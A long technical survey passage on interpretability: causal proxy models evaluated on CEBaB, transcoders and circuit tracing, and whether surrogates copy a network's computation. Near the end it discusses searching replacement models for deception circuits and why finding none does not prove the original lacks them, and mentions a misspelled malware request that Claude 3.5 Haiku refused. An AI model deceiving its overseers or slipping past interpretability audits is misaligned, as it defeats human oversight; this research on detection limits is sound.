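In the example, suppose that food F is on the list, service S is not, and H records S. The best prediction of S from F is 0.8F, so the pseudo-concept is S − 0.8F. The linear model is 3 + 1.6F + 2(S − 0.8F), which equals 3 + 2S, so it fits the classifier perfectly. But the weight on food is still 1.6, because adding a variable to a least-squares regression never changes the weights of variables that it is uncorrelated with.

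The estimated effect is therefore right only if the investigator recalculates the pseudo-concept after changing the food value. The two changes then cancel out and the effect is zero, as it should be. If the pseudo-concept keeps its old value, the estimated effect is still 3.2 stars. Gao and Chen's formula for a single review does recalculate it, but they also present the weights as a global explanation of the model, and those weights still have the same bias.

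Recalculating can also cause the opposite error, where changing the food label changes the prediction too little. H comes from the original review, so it may contain more detail about the praise of the lobster than the label does. The error occurs if the linear model relies on that detail.

Gao and Chen tested the method by hiding one or two of CEBaB's four concepts. With one hidden, the L2 error for BERT was 1.10 for S-Learner and 0.99 for MCCE. With two hidden, the errors were 1.29 and 1.02. These errors are on a different scale from the earlier ones. Approx's error here is 1.52, which is more than the maximum distance between two lists of probabilities (√2, or about 1.41). The outputs are therefore probably the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities.

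The comparison also puts S-Learner at a disadvantage. The original version, from Abraham and colleagues, subtracts one output of the regression from another, while Gao and Chen subtract the explained model's output from the regression's. If the regression rates a review half a star too high, the error mostly cancels out in the original version but remains in full in Gao and Chen's estimate. The pseudo-concepts make the linear model fit individual reviews better, so some of MCCE's advantage may come from reducing an error that the original S-Learner largely avoids.

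### How a causal proxy model learns

The *causal proxy model* of Wu and colleagues is a much larger surrogate, with the same architecture and starting weights as the explained model. The explained model stays frozen while the proxy learns to copy its outputs on real reviews and to predict its outputs on approximate counterfactuals.

Write N(x) for the explained model's output on review x and P(x) for the proxy's. The first loss is

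L_copy = CE(N(x), P(x)),

where CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, which is smallest when the second list of probabilities q equals the first list p. Before comparing the lists, Wu and colleagues divide both models' raw scores by 2, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

The second loss exists in two versions. In the *input-token* version, a new artificial word t stands for each possible change, such as "food becomes negative". If x̃ is the approximate counterfactual, the loss is

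L_token = CE(N(x̃), P(x; t)).

The proxy is trained to predict the explained model's output for the edited review from the original review with the artificial word at the end. For the original lobster review, the explained model might give the highest probability to four stars, and after an edit that makes the lobster terrible, to two stars. The proxy has to predict the output for the edited review from the original text plus the word for bad food.

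The *hidden-state* version uses an interchange intervention, which copies part of a hidden state from a run on another text. Let H be the part of the proxy's hidden state set aside for food, and H_s its value when the proxy reads some other review s that complains about the food. The loss is

L_hidden = CE(N(x̃), P[H ← H_s](x)).

Review s may differ from x in every other respect. But the target reflects only a change in the food, so the proxy does best if H stores information about the food and as little else as possible. In BERT, H is a block of 192 numbers in the tenth layer's state for the first token. Four such blocks, one per concept, fill all 768 numbers of that state.

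In both versions, the second loss has three times the weight of the first. The hidden-state version also has a third loss, with the same weight as the first, that trains a small probe to predict each concept from its block.

The investigator no longer needs a counterfactual text to explain a new review. The estimate is P(x; t) − N(x) in the input-token version and P[H ← H_s](x) − N(x) in the hidden-state version. In both versions, N(x) is the output of the model being explained.

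### The results on CEBaB

Wu and colleagues trained proxies on two kinds of approximate counterfactual. The human-written counterfactuals are the paid workers' edits in the training data, which make 19,684 pairs. For the sampled counterfactuals, they followed Approx and paired each of the 1,755 original reviews with other original reviews whose labels differ in only one concept, which produced 74,574 pairs.

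They also tested GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, for comparison. Given a few example pairs of either kind, GPT-3 wrote a counterfactual for each test review, and the explained model then ran on the new text. The table gives all the results for five-star classifiers. The "best earlier" column shows the lowest score for each measure, so its scores come from several methods.

| Explained model | Measure | Best earlier | Sampled: GPT-3 | Token proxy | Hidden-state proxy | Human-written: GPT-3 | Token proxy | Hidden-state proxy |
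|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| | Norm difference | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Cosine | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| | Norm difference | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
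| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| | Norm difference | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LSTM | L2 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | Cosine | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| | Norm difference | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

For BERT, the token proxy lowered the L2 error from 0.74 to 0.63 with sampled counterfactuals and to 0.45 with human-written ones. Wu and colleagues say that both proxies beat the earlier methods by a large margin in every setting. This is true of the L2 error with human-written counterfactuals, but with sampled ones, some of the gains in norm difference are small, and the hidden-state proxy for RoBERTa only ties.

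Two choices make the results look slightly better than they should. Wu and colleagues used the cosine error on the development data to decide when to stop training. That data consists of human edits, so even the sampled proxies benefited from some human counterfactuals. They also seem to have picked the layer and size of the hidden-state proxy's blocks by comparing scores on the test data. The token proxy has no such blocks and scores about the same, so this second problem is probably minor.

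### GPT-3 as a rival

With human-written examples, GPT-3 almost matches the proxies. It is at most 0.03 worse than the token proxy for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and it beats both proxies on all three measures for the LSTM. It also has a lower norm difference than the hidden-state proxy for every model. This method runs the explained model on a changed text, so a surrogate has little advantage here over using the original directly.

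With sampled examples, the proxies have lower L2 and cosine errors for every model, although GPT-3 has the best norm difference for BERT and RoBERTa. Wu and colleagues conclude that proxies are more robust to poor counterfactuals. But the sampled prompts give GPT-3 little indication that it should edit a review, because each example shows one diner's review followed by a different diner's review with the right labels. In one published prompt, GPT-3 had to rewrite a complaint about disappointing food at a celebrity chef's restaurant so that it also praised the service. It dropped the complaint and wrote "The service was amazing and the food was alright." A prompt that asked for a minimal edit would have been a fairer test and would not have needed human-written examples.

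Later language models do at least as well, judging by ChatGPT's edits in the experiments of Gat and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues paid about $50 for each set of roughly 4,000 GPT-3 texts, which anyone can reuse for another classifier. A proxy has to be retrained for each model it explains, but it can then explain any number of reviews without calling an outside service.

### What happens without the training

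Wu and colleagues removed parts of the hidden-state proxy's training to find out what makes it work. The next table gives the results for BERT with human-written counterfactuals. Macro-F1 measures how well each version predicts star ratings, averaged over the five ratings, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Version | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
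| Without the probe loss | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without the hidden-state loss | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| No training (the explained model itself) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random weights | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The fourth row matters most for comparing in-place methods with substitutes. Its proxy has had no training and is identical to the explained model, so the investigator is swapping hidden states in the explained model itself. The L2 error of 0.80 is the same as for predicting no effect, and the norm difference is nearly as high, so the swap must have barely changed the output. Training the proxy lowered the L2 error from 0.80 to 0.45 and the cosine distance from 0.86 to 0.36.

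The experiment shows only that an arbitrary block is a bad place to intervene, not that in-place interventions fail and substitutes succeed. Wu and colleagues assigned a block of 192 numbers to each concept, but nothing in the explained model's training had put information about food in the block assigned to it. That information may have been spread over all four blocks, or over the states of other words.

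Wu and colleagues describe the result of the untrained swap as a catastrophic failure, which fits BERT and RoBERTa but not GPT-2. On GPT-2, the swap had an L2 error of 0.65, lower than the 0.72 of both Approx and INLP, and a cosine distance of 0.61, close to the best earlier score of 0.59. The GPT-2 block was in the last layer, which feeds directly into the output head, so a change there was more likely to affect the prediction.

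A proper test would first search for the concept in the explained model and then swap, as distributed alignment search does. An investigator could train the search with L_hidden on the same pairs the proxy uses. If the search reached an error near 0.45, the new weights would be unnecessary. If the error stayed near 0.80, the explained model would probably not store the concept in a form that a swap at that site can change.

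Guerner and colleagues' versions of INLP and LEACE that insert the new value provide partial evidence. These methods used concept labels to find the directions but never trained on the model's responses to changed texts, and their L2 errors for BERT were 0.77 and 0.75. The sampled proxies, the closest comparison, had errors of 0.60 to 0.63, so the surrogates still have lower error, though by a smaller margin than the ablation suggests.

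In the version in the table's third row, the probe loss still trained the proxy to make each concept readable from its block, yet swapping the block gave an L2 error of 0.79. The later layers also have to use the block, and only the hidden-state loss trains them to do so. After full training they clearly do use it, since the L2 error rose from 0.45 to 0.70 when Wu and colleagues copied the block from a random review without checking what that review said about the concept.

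### Why random weights get a good direction score

In the last row of the table, a network with random weights has a macro-F1 of 0.08, about what a program could get by giving every review the same rating. Yet its cosine distance of 0.52 is better than the 0.59 of the best earlier method. The same is true for the other three classifiers.

The true effect is N(x̃) − N(x), and the estimate is the proxy's output minus N(x). Because both subtract N(x), they tend to point in a similar direction even if the proxy's output contains no information about the review.

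In the earlier example, the classifier's probabilities for the lobster review are (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.15) and the true effect of terrible lobster is (0.10, 0.40, 0, −0.40, −0.10). A useless proxy that always gives each rating a probability of 0.2 would produce the estimate (0.15, 0.10, 0, −0.30, 0.05), whose cosine distance from the true effect is only 0.18. The distance is small because the classifier gave four stars a high probability, so almost any change has to lower it, and the proxy's estimate includes that drop even though the proxy ignores the review.

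Running the explained model on a randomly chosen training review has the same advantage. Wu and colleagues report a cosine distance of 0.53 for this baseline on BERT, better than the 0.60 they got by choosing a review with matching labels. S-Learner lacks this advantage because it never subtracts the explained model's output.

The proxies' cosine scores should therefore be compared with a different baseline, 0.52. For BERT, the sampled token proxy's score of 0.46 is a small improvement on that baseline, and the human-written version's 0.35 is a large one. The L2 error is a safer guide because random weights score 0.81 on it, no better than predicting no effect.

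### What the proxies' success shows

The proxies may not refute the 2022 conjecture about a tight connection to the original model, because they are connected to that model in three ways.

First, a proxy is trained on the explained model's outputs on counterfactual inputs. None of the methods in the original benchmark used the human edits in the training data, so comparing them with proxies trained on those edits partly measures the effect of having the most relevant data. Proxies trained on sampled counterfactuals allow a fairer comparison because they need only the original reviews and their labels, except when deciding when to stop training.

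Some of the sampled proxies' success may come from averaging. The training data contain about 42 pairs per review, often including several for the same change. The proxy minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the average of the explained model's outputs for those several pairs. Averaging also helps Approx, which had an L2 error of 0.68 for BERT when Gat and colleagues used ten matches per review. If that figure is comparable, the proxy's error of 0.60 to 0.63 is a moderate improvement on averaging the explained model's outputs over ten matches.

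Wu and colleagues argue that extra data alone can't explain the gains. When they gave S-Learner the same counterfactual texts, its L2 error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. But S-Learner reduces every text to four labels, so more data of any kind would help it little. A more informative baseline averages the explained model's measured responses over all the human-written training pairs with the same concept change. Although it uses counterfactual responses directly, it applies the same average to every review, and its L2 error is 0.80. To do better, a method has to adapt its estimate to the review, as the proxies evidently do.

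A related baseline raises doubt about what the proxies have copied. It averages the changes in human readers' ratings without using the explained model. For BERT, it scored 0.81 on L2 and 0.69 on cosine, practically the same as the baseline that averages the model's own responses (0.80 and 0.69). The classifiers respond to these edits much as readers do, so a method can do well on CEBaB by predicting readers' responses instead of the model's. Wu and colleagues did not run the obvious control, a proxy trained on readers' ratings of the edited reviews. If its error were also close to 0.45, the proxies' success would be weak evidence that they closely follow one particular classifier.

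The second connection is the starting weights. The proxy's weights change during training, but it starts as an exact copy of the explained model, so it already gives the explained model's output for every real review. The version with random weights doesn't show how much this helps, because it apparently had no training. Finding out would require training a proxy on the same pairs, starting from the general-purpose BERT or a different architecture. This matters because many companies sell access to a model's outputs but keep the weights secret, so an investigator can't start from a copy.

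The third connection is that each estimate subtracts N(x), the explained model's actual prediction for that review. S-Learner lacks this connection. Subtracting P(x) instead would remove it from a proxy, but Wu and colleagues report no scores for that version.

Gao and Chen later repeated part of the comparison on newly trained classifiers, including one based on Llama 3. With one concept hidden, the token proxy's L2 error for Llama 3 was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for S-Learner and 1.32 for Approx, so the proxy's advantage does not depend on the four classifiers from 2022. MCCE, which uses no counterfactual texts, had an error of 0.78. This suggests that a surrogate can do well without the explained model's answers to edited reviews, although MCCE still uses a language model's hidden states and subtracts the explained model's output.

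### Using the proxy instead of the model

Wu and colleagues propose using the proxy in place of the original model if it rates reviews equally well. To test how well each proxy explains itself, they ran it on the human-edited test reviews, measured its true concept effects, and compared these with the effects it predicted. The table covers the proxies trained on human-written counterfactuals.

| Model | Macro-F1: original | Token proxy | Hidden-state proxy | L2, explaining the original: token | Hidden-state | L2, explaining itself: token | Hidden-state |
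|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Most proxies rate reviews about as well as the original, with the LSTM's token proxy as the main exception. Each proxy's explanations fit the proxy itself better than they fit the original, with an L2 error 0.03 to 0.12 lower. Part of this gap could be due to scale, because a proxy that responds less strongly to concepts would get a lower L2 error even with equally good explanations. Wu and colleagues do not report the size of the proxies' effects.

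The sampled token proxies do not fit the claim that proxies explain themselves better. Their 12 self-explanation scores are identical to their scores for explaining the original models. Either these proxies' ordinary predictions were nearly identical to the originals', or someone entered the same figures twice.

If the hidden-state proxy is deployed in place of the original model, swapping its blocks intervenes directly on the model being explained, and nobody has to show that a surrogate resembles the original. The owner can also use the blocks to control the model. When Wu and colleagues set the food block to "unknown", the correlation between the food labels and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, though the correlations for other concepts also changed.

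Wu and colleagues also used the blocks to trace which words affect the prediction through each concept. Their example is a review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. In a proxy trained without the probe loss, the contribution was +1.11 through the food block and −0.98 through the noise block, as expected, although the word "delicious" also counted towards service. But with the full training, the contribution through the food block was −0.88, even though the review calls the pasta delicious. One sentence is limited evidence, but it shows that a block can pass the benchmark's test and still give a strange account of a particular review.

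Replacing the original model with a proxy has drawbacks that macro-F1 scores do not measure. Wu and colleagues do not report how often a proxy's rating of a review matches the original's. A bank or hospital that had tested and approved the original would have to test the proxy too. Someone who was refused a loan last year wants to know why the original model refused it, and the proxy's explanations apply to that decision only if the proxy behaves like the original.

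## Whether a model that copies the outputs also copies the computation

A surrogate can predict every concept effect correctly and still compute its predictions differently from the model it explains, as three tiny networks show. Each network takes two inputs, F for food and S for service, which are 1 if good and 0 if bad. Each has one hidden unit and outputs 1 to recommend the restaurant. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

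- Network A computes ReLU(F + S − 1).
- Network B computes F − ReLU(F − S).
- Network C computes F + S − 1 + ReLU(1 − F − S).

All three networks recommend a restaurant only if the food and the service are both good, but their hidden units (the ReLU terms) respond to different reviews.

| Review | Output of all three | Hidden unit in A | Hidden unit in B | Hidden unit in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
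| Good food, good service | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good food, bad service | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad food, good service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad food, bad service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose A is the explained model and B is its surrogate. B gets every concept effect right. In both networks, changing the service from good to bad lowers the output by 1 if the food is good and does nothing if the food is bad. But an investigator who looks inside B will report a unit that detects good food with bad service, which A lacks. The investigator will also mispredict the effects of editing A. Switching off the hidden unit in each network makes B recommend every restaurant with good food, whereas A recommends none.

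Unfamiliar inputs can reveal some of these differences. If the food and service are both so-so, with a value of 0.5 each, A outputs 0 and B outputs 0.5. But A and C differ only in their internals. They give the same output for every input, because z + ReLU(−z) equals ReLU(z) for every number z.

### Levels of agreement between separate models

Chlenski and colleagues studied when a model with public weights can explain a closed one, whose provider reveals at most the probabilities of a few likely next words. Their surrogates were existing models rather than trained copies, so the results mainly show whether models that agree in one way also agree in another.

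For a yes-or-no question, they summarise a model's output by its log-odds, ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no). This equals z · v, where z is the model's final hidden state and v is a fixed direction that separates "yes" from "no". They then compare two models at several levels:

- Prediction fidelity is observational. It measures whether the two models' log-odds rise and fall together across questions.
- Attribution fidelity is causal. The investigator deletes one sentence at a time and measures whether the two models' log-odds change in the same way.
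- Mechanistic fidelity is structural. It compares how far each deletion moves the final hidden state, how closely that movement lines up with v, and which words the models attend to.
- Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internals predict the other model's attributions.

For yes-or-no questions, each score is a squared correlation, so 1 means that a straight line relates the two sets of numbers perfectly.

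The eleven models were four from Meta's Llama family, four sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test, BoolQ, has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, which gave 27,516 deletions. WinoGrande tests common-sense reasoning with questions that also have two possible answers. The table gives the median over pairs of models. The rows on internals cover only open models, except the last, which also uses closed models as targets.

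| What they compared | BoolQ, deleting sentences | BoolQ, deleting words | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Attributions | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Average attention | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Distance the hidden state moves | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Alignment of that movement with v | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Surrogate's attention against the other model's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

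The ordering was similar on two other benchmarks, one testing whether a statement follows from a text and the other using multiple-choice reading questions. Across all settings, predictions agreed better than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither prediction fidelity nor mechanistic fidelity implies attribution fidelity.

The mechanistic half of that conclusion follows from how a deletion affects the output. If Δz is the movement of the hidden state, the change in log-odds is

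Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v).

Suppose v has length 1 and deleting a sentence moves both models' hidden states by a distance of 10. If the cosine between this shift and v is 0.3 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the changes along v are 3 and −1. The sentence then supports "yes" in the first model and "no" in the second, even though the distances are equal. Most of the measured cosines were close to zero, so a small difference in direction could reverse the sign.

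Two competent models agree on many predictions simply because both know the right answer, which complicates the comparison between predictions and attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues separated questions by their correct answer, median agreement was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions where the answer was yes, and 0.41 and 0.43 where it was no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much more than predictions did (0.56 versus 0.21 for yes, 0.51 versus 0.20 for no). It is therefore safer to conclude that an investigator can't infer one kind of agreement from the other than to say that models agree about the answer and disagree about the reasons.

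Two closely related models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, scored much higher, with 0.96 for predictions and 0.83 for attributions. A surrogate that starts from the explained model's own weights, like Wu and colleagues' causal proxy models, may also match that model more closely than an unrelated model would, but nobody has yet measured its mechanistic fidelity in this way.

### Replacing a network's layers with readable parts

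Circuit tracing uses a substitute that keeps part of the original network. A layer of a language model typically has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word. MLPs are hard to follow because many neurons take part in each step. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explores replacing them with *transcoders*. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using many units called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

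Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each feature in their *cross-layer transcoder* reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error in the MLP outputs plus a penalty on active features. Their largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active for each word.

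A *replacement model* is the original network with its MLPs swapped for transcoder features. For an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors in early layers carry into later ones and grow.

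To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model, which holds the attention patterns fixed and adds the transcoder's error back as a constant. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is right, because the same correction would make even a random transcoder match. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism.

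### Testing the claims on the original network

Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature affects other features and the output. They treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing the corresponding activity in the original network.

In one graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

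In broader tests on the 18-layer model, they switched off every feature in the graph over 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured effects was 0.72. They also made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In later layers, their directions gradually diverged, and the size of the effect in the replacement model could be badly wrong.

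These tests are easier to pass than they appear. With attention held fixed, a direct link between two features is almost bound to pass, because the investigator adds the first feature's output to the network and the second feature reads it. Only the indirect effects could show that the graph is wrong. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. Holding attention fixed also leaves some computations unexplained. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label on the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

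Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, these groups reproduced many of the original findings. That makes it less likely that an error in the original software produced those findings, but a bias in the method itself could recur in every replication.

Some later work relies mainly on matching outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders and compares the images generated before and after for 512 prompts. The images are qualitatively the same, and the paper concludes that its transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. Producing similar images is a reasonable minimum requirement, but networks A and B would pass the equivalent test.

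### How a good copy can use the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a case where the right mechanism is known. The original network returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units per number to compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns the same solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data, and the transcoder developed a feature that detects p as a whole and outputs p, which the original network doesn't have.

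The sparsity penalty causes this because computing the output for p takes three active features, while memorising it takes one. Olah found that memorising features form when there is enough repetition and enough pressure towards sparsity.

The difference affects the outputs as soon as the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), it writes its value to the first three outputs, and no other feature is active. For p, the transcoder correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If the third input falls to 0.5, the original returns (1, 1, 0.5), but the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) because its first two outputs also depend on the third input.

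Olah's proposed remedy trains the transcoder to match these dependencies as well as the outputs. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. *Jacobian matching* adds the penalty

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which training can estimate cheaply by comparing the two tables along random directions. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. It may not carry over neatly to large models. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also expects part of a real network's Jacobian to be a by-product of many concepts sharing the same neurons, which a good explanation shouldn't copy.

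Training can also favour cross-layer transcoders that skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose steps were known. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits and still matched the network's behaviour.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use helps explain why. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes two vectors of length 1, one to an early layer and one to a later layer, their combined length is √2, or about 1.4. If two separate features each write one of the vectors, the total is 2. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the final result directly than when a later feature computes it from the intermediate one.

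Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible example. When the 18-layer model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", single-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed these into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but it doesn't show a chain in which the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original network contains that chain, the shorter graph misdescribes the network's computation.

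### Meaningless concepts that predict well

A flexible output head can hide even larger errors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) examines image classifiers in which an investigator converts the hidden state into scores for concepts such as "yellow belly". The investigator then trains a new head to classify the image from those scores alone. High accuracy seems to suggest that the decision depends on the concepts.

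Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the concepts are arbitrary mixtures of them: c₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. A new head can recover h₁ as (c₁ + c₂)/3 and h₂ as (c₁ − 2c₂)/3, then classify exactly as the original did. Someone could label c₁ "yellow belly" and c₂ "black crown" without affecting the accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the hidden states vary in only m directions and the original head is linear, m random concepts are enough to reproduce every output.

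Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found the same weakness in earlier ways of scoring concept explanations. They gradually randomised the explanations and checked whether the faithfulness scores fell. The earlier surrogate-based measures failed the check. Those measures turn the concepts back into a hidden state and run the original head on it, so much of the computation happens outside the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, which allows only a weighted sum of the concepts, passed the check.

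### Agreement on familiar data, divergence on new data

Friedman and colleagues reported in 2023 that simplified versions of trained models can agree with the originals on familiar data but diverge from them on new data. Networks A and B diverge in this way when the food and the service are both so-so, and Olah's transcoder diverges near the memorised input.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, looked for the same effect in house prices. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict Californian prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then trained a linear surrogate to copy the network. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions for homes in that range and for the 10% with the highest incomes, but only 29% for the 10% with the lowest. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly non-linear for low-income homes.

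That may be right, but the drop could instead come from lower variance in the network's predictions for low-income homes. The measure is 1 minus the surrogate's mean squared error divided by the variance of the network's predictions. If the variance is 1 and the error is 0.35, the result is 0.65. If the predictions for low-income homes have half the variance, the same error gives 0.30. Reporting the mean squared error for each group would show which explanation is correct.

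A surrogate's accuracy on the real task doesn't show how closely it matches the network, so the two have to be compared directly. For the highest incomes, Eshbaugh's surrogate predicted the true prices better than the network did, which means its predictions there differed from the network's.

Two separately trained models can have similar average losses but perform very differently on unfamiliar inputs. *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer* compares two small language models whose losses on ordinary test data were 1.24 and 1.40. On one test with unfamiliar sequences of letters, their losses were 0.73 and 6.42. This shows the risk of judging similarity by average performance, but it isn't evidence about trained surrogates, because neither model had learned to copy the other.

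### What a failed search in a proxy can show

Barez and colleagues describe a safety researcher who searches a replacement model for circuits that produce deception and finds none. The researcher can conclude only that the search found no such circuits in the replacement, not that the original has none, because the two networks may compute the same outputs differently. Similarly, anyone who searched network B for a unit that responds only when food and service are both good would find nothing, although A's unit does exactly that.

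*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) makes the inference that Barez and colleagues warn against. It uses transcoders to examine language models of four sizes and finds that the smallest has no circuits of the type it calls extractive. The paper concludes that poor transcoders aren't the reason, because the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's in 98.7% of cases. This match shows that the replacement can do the task, but it could do so without extractive circuits even if the original uses them.

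A claim that a mechanism exists is easier to check, because the investigator can change the relevant activity in the original network and see what happens. When a search finds nothing, there is nothing to change. The experiments of Ameisen and colleagues suggest several ways in which a real mechanism could go missing:

- It may lie in the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling, nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was unexplained error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
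- It may work by keeping a feature inactive, and the graphs show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names suppress. To explain an invented answer, an investigator has to know why those features stayed off.
- The transcoder may have split it into pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all of them.

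Barez and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first uses interchange interventions, which copy part of a hidden state from one run into another. Researchers can test whether matching swaps have the same effect in the proxy and the original, then train the proxy to match the original's effects. The second is to prove a limit on how much two networks' internal computations can differ when one reconstructs the other to a given accuracy. Nobody has such a limit for large models, and A and C show that it could never be derived from accurate outputs alone.

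A failed search can be evidence that a mechanism is absent if the investigator knows how often the search would find one that is present. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a certain mechanism, and the search never reports one that isn't there. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4% if the search detects 60% of such mechanisms, and to about 0.2% if it detects 98%. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by planting known mechanisms in models, as Liu and Chen did to test edited hidden states, and then searching for them through a proxy. This estimate could be too high, because mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones.

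### The case for using a proxy anyway

The strictest standard would rule out methods that have no replacement. People outside a company usually can't see inside its models. When Chlenski and colleagues ran their study, even the probabilities needed to measure prediction fidelity weren't available for the Claude and GPT-5 families. An auditor without access to a model's internals has to study a proxy's internals or do without internal evidence.

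Replacement models also have much less freedom than a surrogate trained only on final outputs, because a transcoder has to reproduce what each MLP does. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The comparison is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because they can compute a later layer's output at an earlier layer.

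An investigator can also validate a proxy for one purpose without showing that it works like the original in general. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters to find the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for guessing. On the other questions, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence did not help identify the questions on which it was reliable.

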